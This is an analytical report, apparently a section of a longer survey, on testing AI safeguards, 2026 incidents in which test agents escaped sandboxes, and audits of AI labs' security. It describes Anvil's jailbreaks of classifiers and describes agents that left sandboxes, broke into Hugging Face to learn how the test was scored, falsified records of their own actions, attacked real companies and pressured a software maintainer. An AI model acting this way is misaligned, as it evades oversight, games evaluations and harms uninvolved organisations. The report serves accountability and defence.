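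In mid-November, the company published the fuller account it had promised, which gave the system's name as Anvil. Anvil runs many copies of Claude in parallel. 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the publication, covers two further comparisons, one on hacking tasks that Claude's safeguards should prevent and the other on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which Anthropic hides from users.

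| Target | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons classifiers, 24 pairs | Best submission tied in 1 pair | Won 23 pairs in 24 to 48 hours |
| Hacking tasks, 24 pairs of task and model version | Tried 22 pairs and reported success in 11, of which Anthropic accepted 2 | Succeeded in all 24, each within 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

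The test of hidden reasoning comes closest to testing how well a company protects its secrets, but a leak reveals text the model wrote, not the model's weights.

Anvil's lead over people is harder to measure than the score of 23 to 0 suggests. In one of the bounties on the biological classifiers, testers worked 430 hours over more than seven weeks, less than a tenth of the estimated effort in the first bounty. They found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three more. Where the best human submission achieved little, Anvil could win with a modest result. The 24 pairs are also not independent trials, because a method that works on one question or one generation of classifiers may well work on the next.

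According to 凤凰网, Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average even when Anthropic compared equal numbers of requests, so its advantage did not come only from making more attempts. Its three universal jailbreaks outperformed the two best that people had submitted.

People were still better at varying their attacks. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of both sides' attempts into 54 types of strategy. Both sides used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used 6. The 18 used only by people were less effective, with a median score of 0.38 against 0.65 for Anvil's 6. But an attacker needs only one that works, and a developer that relied on Anvil alone might leave some of the 18 untested. Sampling may have exaggerated the difference in variety, since a strategy missing from Anvil's sample could appear elsewhere in its records.

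### A test that the company set and judged

Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the bounties, chose the questions, built the challenger and judged the outcome. It concluded that Anvil's findings were more substantial in aggregate than the bounty's, "which is the test we set". A company in this position can reach a favourable result without being dishonest, because many small choices, such as how to score severity or when to stop the clock, can each lean the same way without anyone noticing.

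The original goal, for example, covered chemical and biological weapons, whereas the announced comparison covered only the biological classifiers. The goal also referred to the participants' "collective abilities", but Anthropic compared the single best human submission in each pair, which is a fair measure of the worst damage people could do. Counting the different weaknesses each side found might have favoured the people, given their 18 strategies.

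The hacking tasks show how much the judge's rules can affect the results. Two outside expert teams reported success in 11 of the 22 pairs they tried. Anthropic rejected nine because the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the code. Its definition required the guarded model to carry out every step. That rule isolates the effect of the safeguards, but a real criminal would be willing to use two models. The experts' success rate was 9% under Anthropic's rule and would have been 50% under a rule that accepted any successful attack.

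Within two days, Anthropic's own system got substantial harmful information past classifiers that the company had used to protect the public. This part of the result is more credible because Anthropic had little reason to invent an unflattering finding, and it is strong evidence that the classifiers had serious weaknesses. The evidence that Anvil outperforms skilled people in general, however, depends on Anthropic's scoring.

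An outsider could check the second claim by grading human and automated submissions without knowing which was which, and by using new questions that neither side had seen. Human testers should also receive the same tools and information as Anvil. Repeating the test from outside would be difficult, because Anvil needs a version of Claude without its usual safeguards. When Anthropic left those safeguards on, they stopped up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, most at the first request. The company has recently committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models, who would be well placed to repeat the test.

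### Retests and disclosure

A successful attack in a contest proves that the tested version had a weakness. Once the developer has repaired it, the new version has to be attacked again, and Anthropic's work on hidden reasoning shows that the result depends on the kind of retest. When the company replayed a fixed set of old attacks against improved classifiers, the share that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. Anvil, which could adapt its attacks, still got through but needed about three times as many requests. On the model Opus 5.5, for example, the number of requests needed for half of Anvil's sessions to produce a substantial leak rose from 2,631 to 9,003.

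In the adaptive test, attacks still succeeded after the repair but took more requests, whereas the replay alone would have made the problem look almost solved. The repair can still be worthwhile, since more requests give the company more chances to notice the attacker and close the account. In real traffic, successful extraction of hidden reasoning fell from 33.8% to zero on the model Fable 5.1, and from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5. Anthropic cautioned that it had made other improvements in the same period.

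A developer can also repair a model so narrowly that it passes only the tests used during the repair. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes an experiment, inspired by Anvil, that guarded against this. An AI agent tried to make another model safer. It could check its progress on 338 questions as often as it liked, but a separate set of 337 was used only to judge its final choice. A contest organiser could likewise withhold some successful attacks from the engineers until they finish the repair.

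A developer can also retest by bringing back the same people. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the participants in a bounty that ended in May 2025 moved straight on to a new one that also targeted the classifiers. These participants already knew how earlier versions had failed. New entrants would be more likely to try something the first group had never considered, so a developer would do best to invite both.

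Jailbreaks are harder to disclose than ordinary software flaws. If an entrant publishes a working jailbreak, anyone can copy it until the developer repairs the model, and some of the answers it produces may themselves be dangerous. But if everything stays secret, outsiders cannot tell how serious a finding is or whether the developer fixed it. A company could avoid both problems by publishing each jailbreak's severity, the date it received the report and the date a retest showed the jailbreak no longer worked, while withholding the method. For now, readers would struggle to compare the severities, because developers and governments have no agreed scale for jailbreaks, as Anthropic pointed out in 2026 when it proposed one for discussion.

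## The 2026 test-environment breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers switch off some of a model's safeguards to measure how well it can hack, because the safeguards could block attacks that the model is able to carry out. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model off the internet. In 2026, models under test by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) went beyond the limits of their tests, and some broke into the systems of uninvolved organisations.

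### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, whose 898 hacking tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task, attempted the test in parallel. Each was supposed to work alone and offline. But some agents whose tasks seemed impossible left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

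From July 11 to 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, looking for clues about how ExploitGym scores answers. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. By July 19, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The attack on Hugging Face could not have raised any agent's score. The agents had worked out the answers days earlier but expected a check in the scorer to reject them, and OpenAI's version of the scorer did not have that check.

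OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice, as the timeline in the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 shows.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
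| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package store | OpenAI repaired the store and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and linked them to Hugging Face on July 20 |

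The alarm on June 27 worked, and the responders identified the message board. An auditor who checked only that alerts went off and staff investigated them would have passed this control. A better test would be to pick a past alert and ask who had authority to stop the run, and whether that person learned enough to decide.

### One supplier, two developers

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic began searching its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI developers, had left test machines connected to the internet, but Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that there was no connection. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

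In one test, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In a third, it broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it recognised that the target was real. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the breach.

On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website in a test that Irregular had misconfigured, again because the site's name matched that of a fictional target.

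AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access, according to its *Incident Report*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the project's maintainer. According to Out-Law, AISI had not "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing online.

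AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour. The earliest Anthropic incident known at the time had gone undetected for about three months.

### Whether audits covered the test environments

Agents first reached the internet and first took control of the package store in the year to June 30, 2026, the period covered by OpenAI's latest SOC 2 audit. But the audit's public scope does not mention research systems, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products. An auditor could therefore give a clean SOC 2 opinion for that year despite the incident.

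Anthropic's public scope does not mention outside testers' machines either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's internal security "was not a contributing factor" in the July 30 incidents, in which Claude attacked other companies. The company had begun a company-wide security drive in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It concedes that this drive missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

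Anthropic's security depended partly on its outside testers because it gave them models with safeguards removed. Ordinary customers get Claude with classifiers that block hacking, but Irregular got it without them. Anthropic admits that it was relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, so one wrong network setting at the supplier was enough to connect the model to the internet.

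Testers can also be targets. METR, which tests models for both developers, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

### Who was reading the logs

Twenty-nine members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic on August 10, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). In the letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), the members asked whether the company had verified Irregular's test environment, why Irregular had not detected the incidents, and whether Anthropic had helped design or review Irregular's logging.

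Anthropic had already acknowledged that both companies "could have reviewed evaluation transcripts or network logs more thoroughly". It replied to the letter on August 24, but Casar (2026), a Democrat from Texas, objected that the reply did not address whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before July 23. He repeated the question and also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

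The answer matters because transcripts and network logs reveal different things. A transcript contains what the model wrote and did, but a reader who believes the test is sealed may mistake an attack on a real company for part of the exercise. A network log lists connections, so if a test is supposed to be offline, a single connection to a public website proves that something is wrong without anyone having to interpret the model's reasoning.

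In their letter to OpenAI, the members asked whether the company's test systems ran without monitoring by default (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). OpenAI has since confirmed that the AI monitors it uses to read models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. In his follow-up, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Neither company released the logs the members had requested.

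### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI chose the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with METR on seven questions about the agents and the test. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so METR's findings cannot show whether OpenAI's security was adequate. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers rather than reporting independently to the public.

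METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all of them small-scale. Auditors now have to consider whether models, as well as employees, might alter the logs that record the models' actions.

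The investigators checked whether their evidence was complete, much as a good auditor would. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them repeats, from a broader search. METR then picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

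Reading the transcripts was harder because many were millions of tokens long. METR delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR stated that, apart from cases marked in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some decisions during drafting and redaction.

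Casar dismissed the arrangement as giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access". He was right about the scope, because the agreed dates left out the warning in May and the compromise of OpenAI's research cluster. But OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, and it twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps they had found.

### The inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic offered broader terms in September. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides can extend it. As of November 23, METR's list of publications contained no report on these incidents.

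In August, before the inquiry began, Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR when it found a set that its July search of 141,006 runs had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude had written that it believed the targets were simulated. The August letter from Congress questioned whether a model's written reasoning could support that conclusion. By September 9, Anthropic had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. In the reruns, Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, kept attacking until the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Anthropic now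 attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, and says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

### New rules for runs and testers

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. On August 26, its largest planned run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all such training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

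Another new rule addresses the mistake of June 27. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor could easily test this by comparing the time of each alert with the time of the pause, but that would not show how well the monitors work. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities.

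Anthropic paused its outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under new practices. It has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these steps:

- Keep tests offline by default, and verify the settings before each evaluation.
- Let the model try to escape the sandbox first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each task can be solved.
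- Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, in the form of instructions.
- Monitor every run in real time, and end any that goes beyond its scope.

The first step would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, and the third removes a condition that led many of OpenAI's agents to look for another way. But the published practices do not require testers to prove that they follow them. Without the right to inspect testers' settings and logs, Anthropic would again be relying on an understanding between two companies.

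### An inquiry compared with a scheduled audit

| | Scheduled audit | Inquiry after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Start | On a planned date, even if nothing seems wrong | After somebody has noticed the harm |
| Where examiners look | Systems within the agreed scope | The route the incident took, including systems that no audit covered |
| What they can learn | How often a control failed during the period | How several failures combined |
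| What they may miss | Rare events and excluded systems | Similar faults elsewhere, and incidents that nobody noticed |
| Evidence | Routine records, if the company kept them | Detailed records, some of which the attack or the clean-up may have destroyed |

Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were involved in the three incidents it disclosed in July. An auditor who read 300 of those runs at random would have had about a 1.3% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic's own reviews had a similar weakness, because they generally covered only a sample of transcripts after the tests. But an auditor did not need to find an attack, because trying to open a public web page from inside Irregular's test environment would have exposed the fault before any model used it.

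At OpenAI, an auditor could have found that the monitors did not cover ExploitGym by comparing the list of evaluations with the list of monitored systems. The auditor would probably not have discovered the unknown flaws in the package store, or predicted that agents would organise themselves through it. METR could reconstruct that behaviour in detail, but only after the attack, when OpenAI's rebuild of the store in early July had already erased the earlier messages.

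### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders who work inside a company all year could combine some advantages of both. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually have. In its roadmap, it promises to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments can support such access, including who pays the evaluators, what they may see and how to protect their independence.

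Independence will be the hardest of these to secure. METR's investigators felt pressure to preserve a good relationship after six days on OpenAI's premises, and an embedded evaluator would depend on the company's cooperation every day. The right to publish matters as much as access. An evaluator embedded with OpenAI's researchers in late May could have asked about the message board roughly six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the redaction terms that METR accepted would have allowed OpenAI to keep the answer from the public.

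## The December 2026 security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs, but protection against leading state hacking groups begins at level 4.

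Two days earlier, the US National Security Agency had warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened the encryption that protects sensitive data. A state that stole the model behind such a discovery might be able to reproduce the discovery. But the ratings concern model weights. A company that reached level 4 for its weights could still lose the discovery in a single email, because a written account of a weakness in encryption is a much smaller file than a model.

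### What each source supports

The rating comes only from the two unnamed people. It is unclear whether they wrote the reviews, read them or heard about them. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has looked into both companies' security, said on the record that neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3". She may have relied on the same reviews, so her statement may not be independent evidence. Reuters could not verify the report.

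Accounts also differ on who reviewed the companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND with the scale but does not name the reviewers. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli report, refers to assessments "at" the two companies, which could suggest that the reviewers had inside access. Anthropic said that RAND made the assessments and did so without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Its objection does not establish who reviewed OpenAI, or how.

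Reports of the rating became harsher as the story spread. A summary in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both companies below the "required" level 3, but the article's main text places them "at or below" that level. RAND does not require companies to reach any level.

Neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment. In November, before the ratings, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology, data and people as "a matter of national importance" (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

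### How far Anthropic's objection goes

A reviewer without inside access can still show that a company falls short of a security level by finding one open route of attack, however well the company defends the others. To confirm that the company meets the level, the reviewer has to examine every route, which is hardly possible from outside.

Anthropic's objection is therefore weak against the claim that the company is below level 4. Its own August 2026 Risk Report put the strongest state attackers and insiders out of scope. The objection is much stronger against the rating "just below level 3", because whether a company reaches level 3 or falls just short may depend on controls that Anthropic has not described publicly. The experts RAND interviewed also disagreed about details of level 3, so two raters with the same evidence could disagree about whether a company meets it.

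Anthropic could fully meet its own standard, ASL-3, and still fall short of RAND's level 3, because level 3 covers threats from insiders with access to the weights, which ASL-3 leaves out.

The August report covers events up to July 15, as thezvi pointed out, and the news accounts don't give the dates when the reviewers gathered their evidence. Anthropic may have closed or opened gaps since then.

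### Rating a company from outside

An outside rater has more to work with than company statements. The table lists five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and hires | OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles | New staff show what a company is paying for, not whether its controls work |
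| Disclosed controls | Anthropic lists ten, including hardware security keys, separated networks and limits on where staff may store data in the cloud | The company may have better controls that it keeps secret, or many exceptions to the ones it lists |
| Incidents | Contractors used a stolen API key to run Anthropic's models | A candid company looks worse than a silent one |
| Warnings to investors | Anthropic expects people to apply for jobs under false identities | Companies have legal reasons to list dangers, whether or not they are well defended |
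| Interviews | A former employee could describe who was able to open the weights | The person may know one team's practices, or last year's |

The information about the hires comes from Constantin's article, and the list of controls comes from ai.rud.is. Constantin also reported that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. A rater can reasonably infer from this that OpenAI takes physical spying seriously. However, a spy could also reach the weights from other places, such as a partner's data centre, which turnstiles in OpenAI's offices don't protect.

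Outside raters can score a company too low because they see no evidence of a control that exists, or too high because they trust a published list of controls that staff bypass every week. In early April 2026, only people at Anthropic or its vendors, or someone with the tip that alerted the company, could have taken the stolen API key into account.

Such ratings also go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies' safety practices using evidence gathered up to June 3. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about five weeks later, so the index could not cover the year's most informative security failure.

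The penalty for candour is the hardest of these problems to fix. Anthropic's 186-page August report describes many of the company's own mistakes. If a rater lowers the grade for each admission, other developers will learn to admit less. Publishing a range would be fairer. A company that discloses little might receive "between SL1 and SL3", while one that opens its records might receive "SL2 to SL3", even if the records contain embarrassing findings. Readers would then know from a wide range that the company had not given outsiders enough information to judge it.

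### Rating a company from inside

Reviewers with inside access can test controls instead of reading about them. An incident in Anthropic's August report, which ai.rud.is recounts, shows what they might find. Anthropic was not logging one employee's use of AI, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one sub-agent deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

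An outside rater would not have known about this gap. An inside auditor could have found it before the incident by checking the list of people with access to the cluster against the list of people whose AI use the company monitors. Reading the monitoring logs would not have been enough, because people who had access but were not monitored did not appear in them.

In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI use and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

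Inside access can introduce its own errors. The rating may be too high if the company leaves a research server out of scope, or too low if the red team starts with an advantage, such as an internal account, that the report doesn't mention. An auditor who spends months with the defenders may also come to share their view of which attacks are likely.

Outside ratings and inside audits work best together. An outside rater can list the cloud providers, contractors and office sites a company appears to depend on, without seeing the company's own list. The inside auditor then has to account for each one.

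### Confirming level 3

To confirm that a developer can probably stop both of RAND's level 3 attackers, a group of ten professionals with up to $1 million and an insider with real access, an auditor would need at least the following:

1. **Every copy of the weights.** Some of the most valuable copies belong to models that customers never use. thezvi describes an Anthropic model called Model 2, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which the company intends to keep for internal use. An auditor who started from the list of commercial products would miss it.
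2. **A year of access records.** The auditor would trace each reading of the weights to a second person's approval, and examine every use of emergency access.
3. **Evidence about hiring.** If false applicants target the company, the auditor could check how it verified the identities of recent hires. With permission, a tester could also apply under a false name.
4. **Evidence about detection.** The auditor would compare everyone and everything that can reach the weights, including AI agents, with what the company monitors. Anthropic's automated monitors read only 0.2% of one large category of internal AI traffic. If an insider's agent needed ten requests for a theft, the chance that the monitors would read even one of them would be about 2%.
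5. **A demanding red-team test.** The outside team should have the access to designs and code that RAND asks for, and should use current AI models, since criminals can.
6. **A list of exceptions.** For each system that does not follow the rules, the auditor would ask whether it offers a route to the weights and when the company will repair it.

Even a failed attack by an excellent red team would leave a lot of doubt. RAND's definition requires only that the system "can likely thwart" the attack. If "likely" means at least 80% of the time, the auditor would need to show that such attacks succeed at most 20% of the time. One failed attack shows, with 95% confidence, only that they succeed less than 95% of the time. Showing the 20% limit with the same confidence would take 14 independent failed attacks in a row, because 0.8^14 is 4.4%. Each attack would cost $1 million and take several months,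 for a total cost of $14 million.

Because no auditor will run 14 such attacks, a level 3 rating must rest mainly on reasoning about which step of each attack the controls would stop, how often they failed during the year, and what would happen if one failed. The red team's job is to find mistakes in that reasoning.

### Confirming level 4

A full rehearsal of a level 4 attack would occupy 100 specialists for a year. Fourteen rehearsals would cost $140 million, so the auditor has to rely even more on reasoning and partial tests.

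Some controls protect less against an attacker with more time. Limiting outgoing data to one megabyte per second means that copying two terabytes takes 23 days, which may be enough of a delay against a gang in a hurry. But an attacker with a whole year needs only about 63 kilobytes per second, which is easy to hide in ordinary traffic. An auditor should check that no administrator can raise the limit through software, and that it restricts the total amount leaving over a year as well as the speed.

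The auditor also has to assume that the attackers know of software flaws that nobody else does. One way to test defences against such an attack is to give the red team the access such a flaw might provide, such as full control of an engineer's laptop or a cloud administrator's account, and see whether the remaining defences protect a set of dummy weights. The auditor should repeat the test from several starting points, because a state could choose whichever one works.

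State-backed attackers may also have physical access and influence over people. The auditor would need to inspect partners' data centres, compare a sample of machines with their approved designs, and check whether a technician can read weights from a machine's memory. Background checks on new employees are not enough. According to Constantin, Anthropic warned investors that states and competitors could pressure its staff after they join, so the auditor would look for continuing checks and a safe way for employees to report threats.

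Private auditors may not know enough about states' methods to do all this. Rosen wants the US government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist help, and an auditor with security clearance would need the same information to choose realistic attacks. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND include independent penetration tests by the government in their strictest model of oversight, which they consider best able to defend against states. They also suggest giving developers more access to the government's programmes for vetting personnel.

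Rosen said that better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict employees' access. Each of these steps would slow the companies down by making work harder for researchers, who now move data and models around freely. A company that claims level 4 without these difficulties should be able to explain how it avoided them.

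### Making level 5 testable

RAND describes level 5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" the most capable states, which is too vague to test. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard replaces part of this description with measurable requirements, such as a physical limit on data crossing the boundary around the weights. An auditor could trace every cable across that boundary, measure how much each can carry, and count the encrypted storage devices that staff use for larger transfers.

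Even with these measurements, someone would have to decide how low the limit must be, because an attacker with three years could remove two terabytes at only about 21 kilobytes per second. They would also have to decide whether two terabytes is the right size, since thieves could compress the model. The auditor would need to look for routes that don't use the cables, such as an employee carrying out a device. Still, two auditors who measured the same cables should get the same answer, whereas RAND's experts could not agree when they discussed the top of the scale.

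With a finished standard, auditors could also say how far a company is from level 5. Some of the standard's requirements affect the design of data centres that companies are planning now, so auditing those plans could be useful years before anyone can audit the completed data centres.

### The levels that developers name

By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies usually describe what a company intends to do once its models become more dangerous, so a security level named in a policy is not necessarily one the company has reached.

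Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale directly in 2025. It recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Anthropic likewise recommends roughly SL4 for models at its AI research threshold. Both companies direct these recommendations at the whole industry, partly because one developer's strong security does little good if a thief can steal a similar model from another.

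Anthropic declared in November that it had met this threshold. If the December ratings are right, the company is at least one level below its own recommendation, though it never promised to reach SL4 alone. The gap is large because SL4 should stop an attacker with a state's backing and ten times the people and money of the attacker in SL3.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, models used only inside the company may need stronger security than those it sells. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this an exception among developers' policies and proposes that internal models should at least be secure against the attackers in RAND's SL4. The proposal is sensible because a company's most capable model is often one it has not released. A single rating for a whole company can therefore be misleading. A developer might protect its unreleased model at SL4 and the copies that serve customers at SL3,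 and a reader would need both ratings to know what a thief could take.

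## Proposed audit levels and legal duties

A security level describes how strong a company's defences are. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how closely those defences have been examined. The two scales are independent, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's security is poor.

Under the proposal, outsiders with deep access to non-public information would audit a leading developer's claims about safety and security. Several contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the work well, but they also stand to gain if audits become compulsory.

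### The four assurance levels

The costs in the table are loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through an interface like the one customers use, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
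| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months or more | Some of the models' inner workings, security documents, samples of logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and staff in several departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
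| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus logs that reveal tampering, tests of hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody is using an evasion technique unknown to the system's designers | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss fraud. At AAL-3 they should uncover most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where nobody can assume honesty, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

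Suppose again that an administrator switches off two-party approval for a weekend in March. An AAL-1 auditor would read the approval policy and interview a manager, but would probably not learn of the change. An AAL-2 auditor might sample the access log, but would be unlikely to find four bad requests among thousands. An AAL-3 auditor reviews exceptions to the safety rules as they happen, and could ask about the change that weekend.

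Even an AAL-3 auditor might miss a technician who attaches equipment to a machine in a partner's data centre, because the monitoring could show that machine working normally. At AAL-4, inspectors could visit the data centre with little notice, and specialists would take apart a sample of the hardware to look for tampering. Insiders could also earn a reward for reporting a theft.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers because it matches the best current practice and auditors can already do it. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that had a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. At that level, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they examine the company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best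 and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought they might become possible in early and late 2027 respectively if investment began soon.

AAL-1 is a weak minimum for security, because an auditor who mostly sends questions to a model learns almost nothing about who can copy it. A SOC 2 Type 2 auditor samples records, which tests the controls within the agreed scope more thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public service well and its weight storage poorly. For protecting weights, AAL-2 is the first level likely to add much to the audits developers already buy.

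Auditors had carried out early AAL-1 pilots before the proposal appeared. Since then, METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic has come closest to a pilot of AAL-2, because its staff read internal records and attacked both companies' monitoring systems. But each project covered a narrow set of questions, and none audited how the company protects its weights. The evaluators Anthropic plans to embed might stay as long as AAL-3 requires, but they would also need the authority to examine anything they chose.

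### What an internal audit department could do

An outside auditor who visits for a few months each year can't watch a security control all the time. Listed companies and banks usually have an internal audit department to do this. Its staff work for the company but report directly to the board, so the managers they examine do not decide what the board hears.

Gomez and colleagues divide the work of such a department at an AI developer into three parts: the models, the systems around them, and how the company makes decisions. The second part includes protection of weights, access controls, logging and incident response. It is easier to staff than the first because ordinary computer auditors already have most of the skills. Their findings also stay valid longer than the results of tests of a model's behaviour, which go out of date as people invent new jailbreaks.

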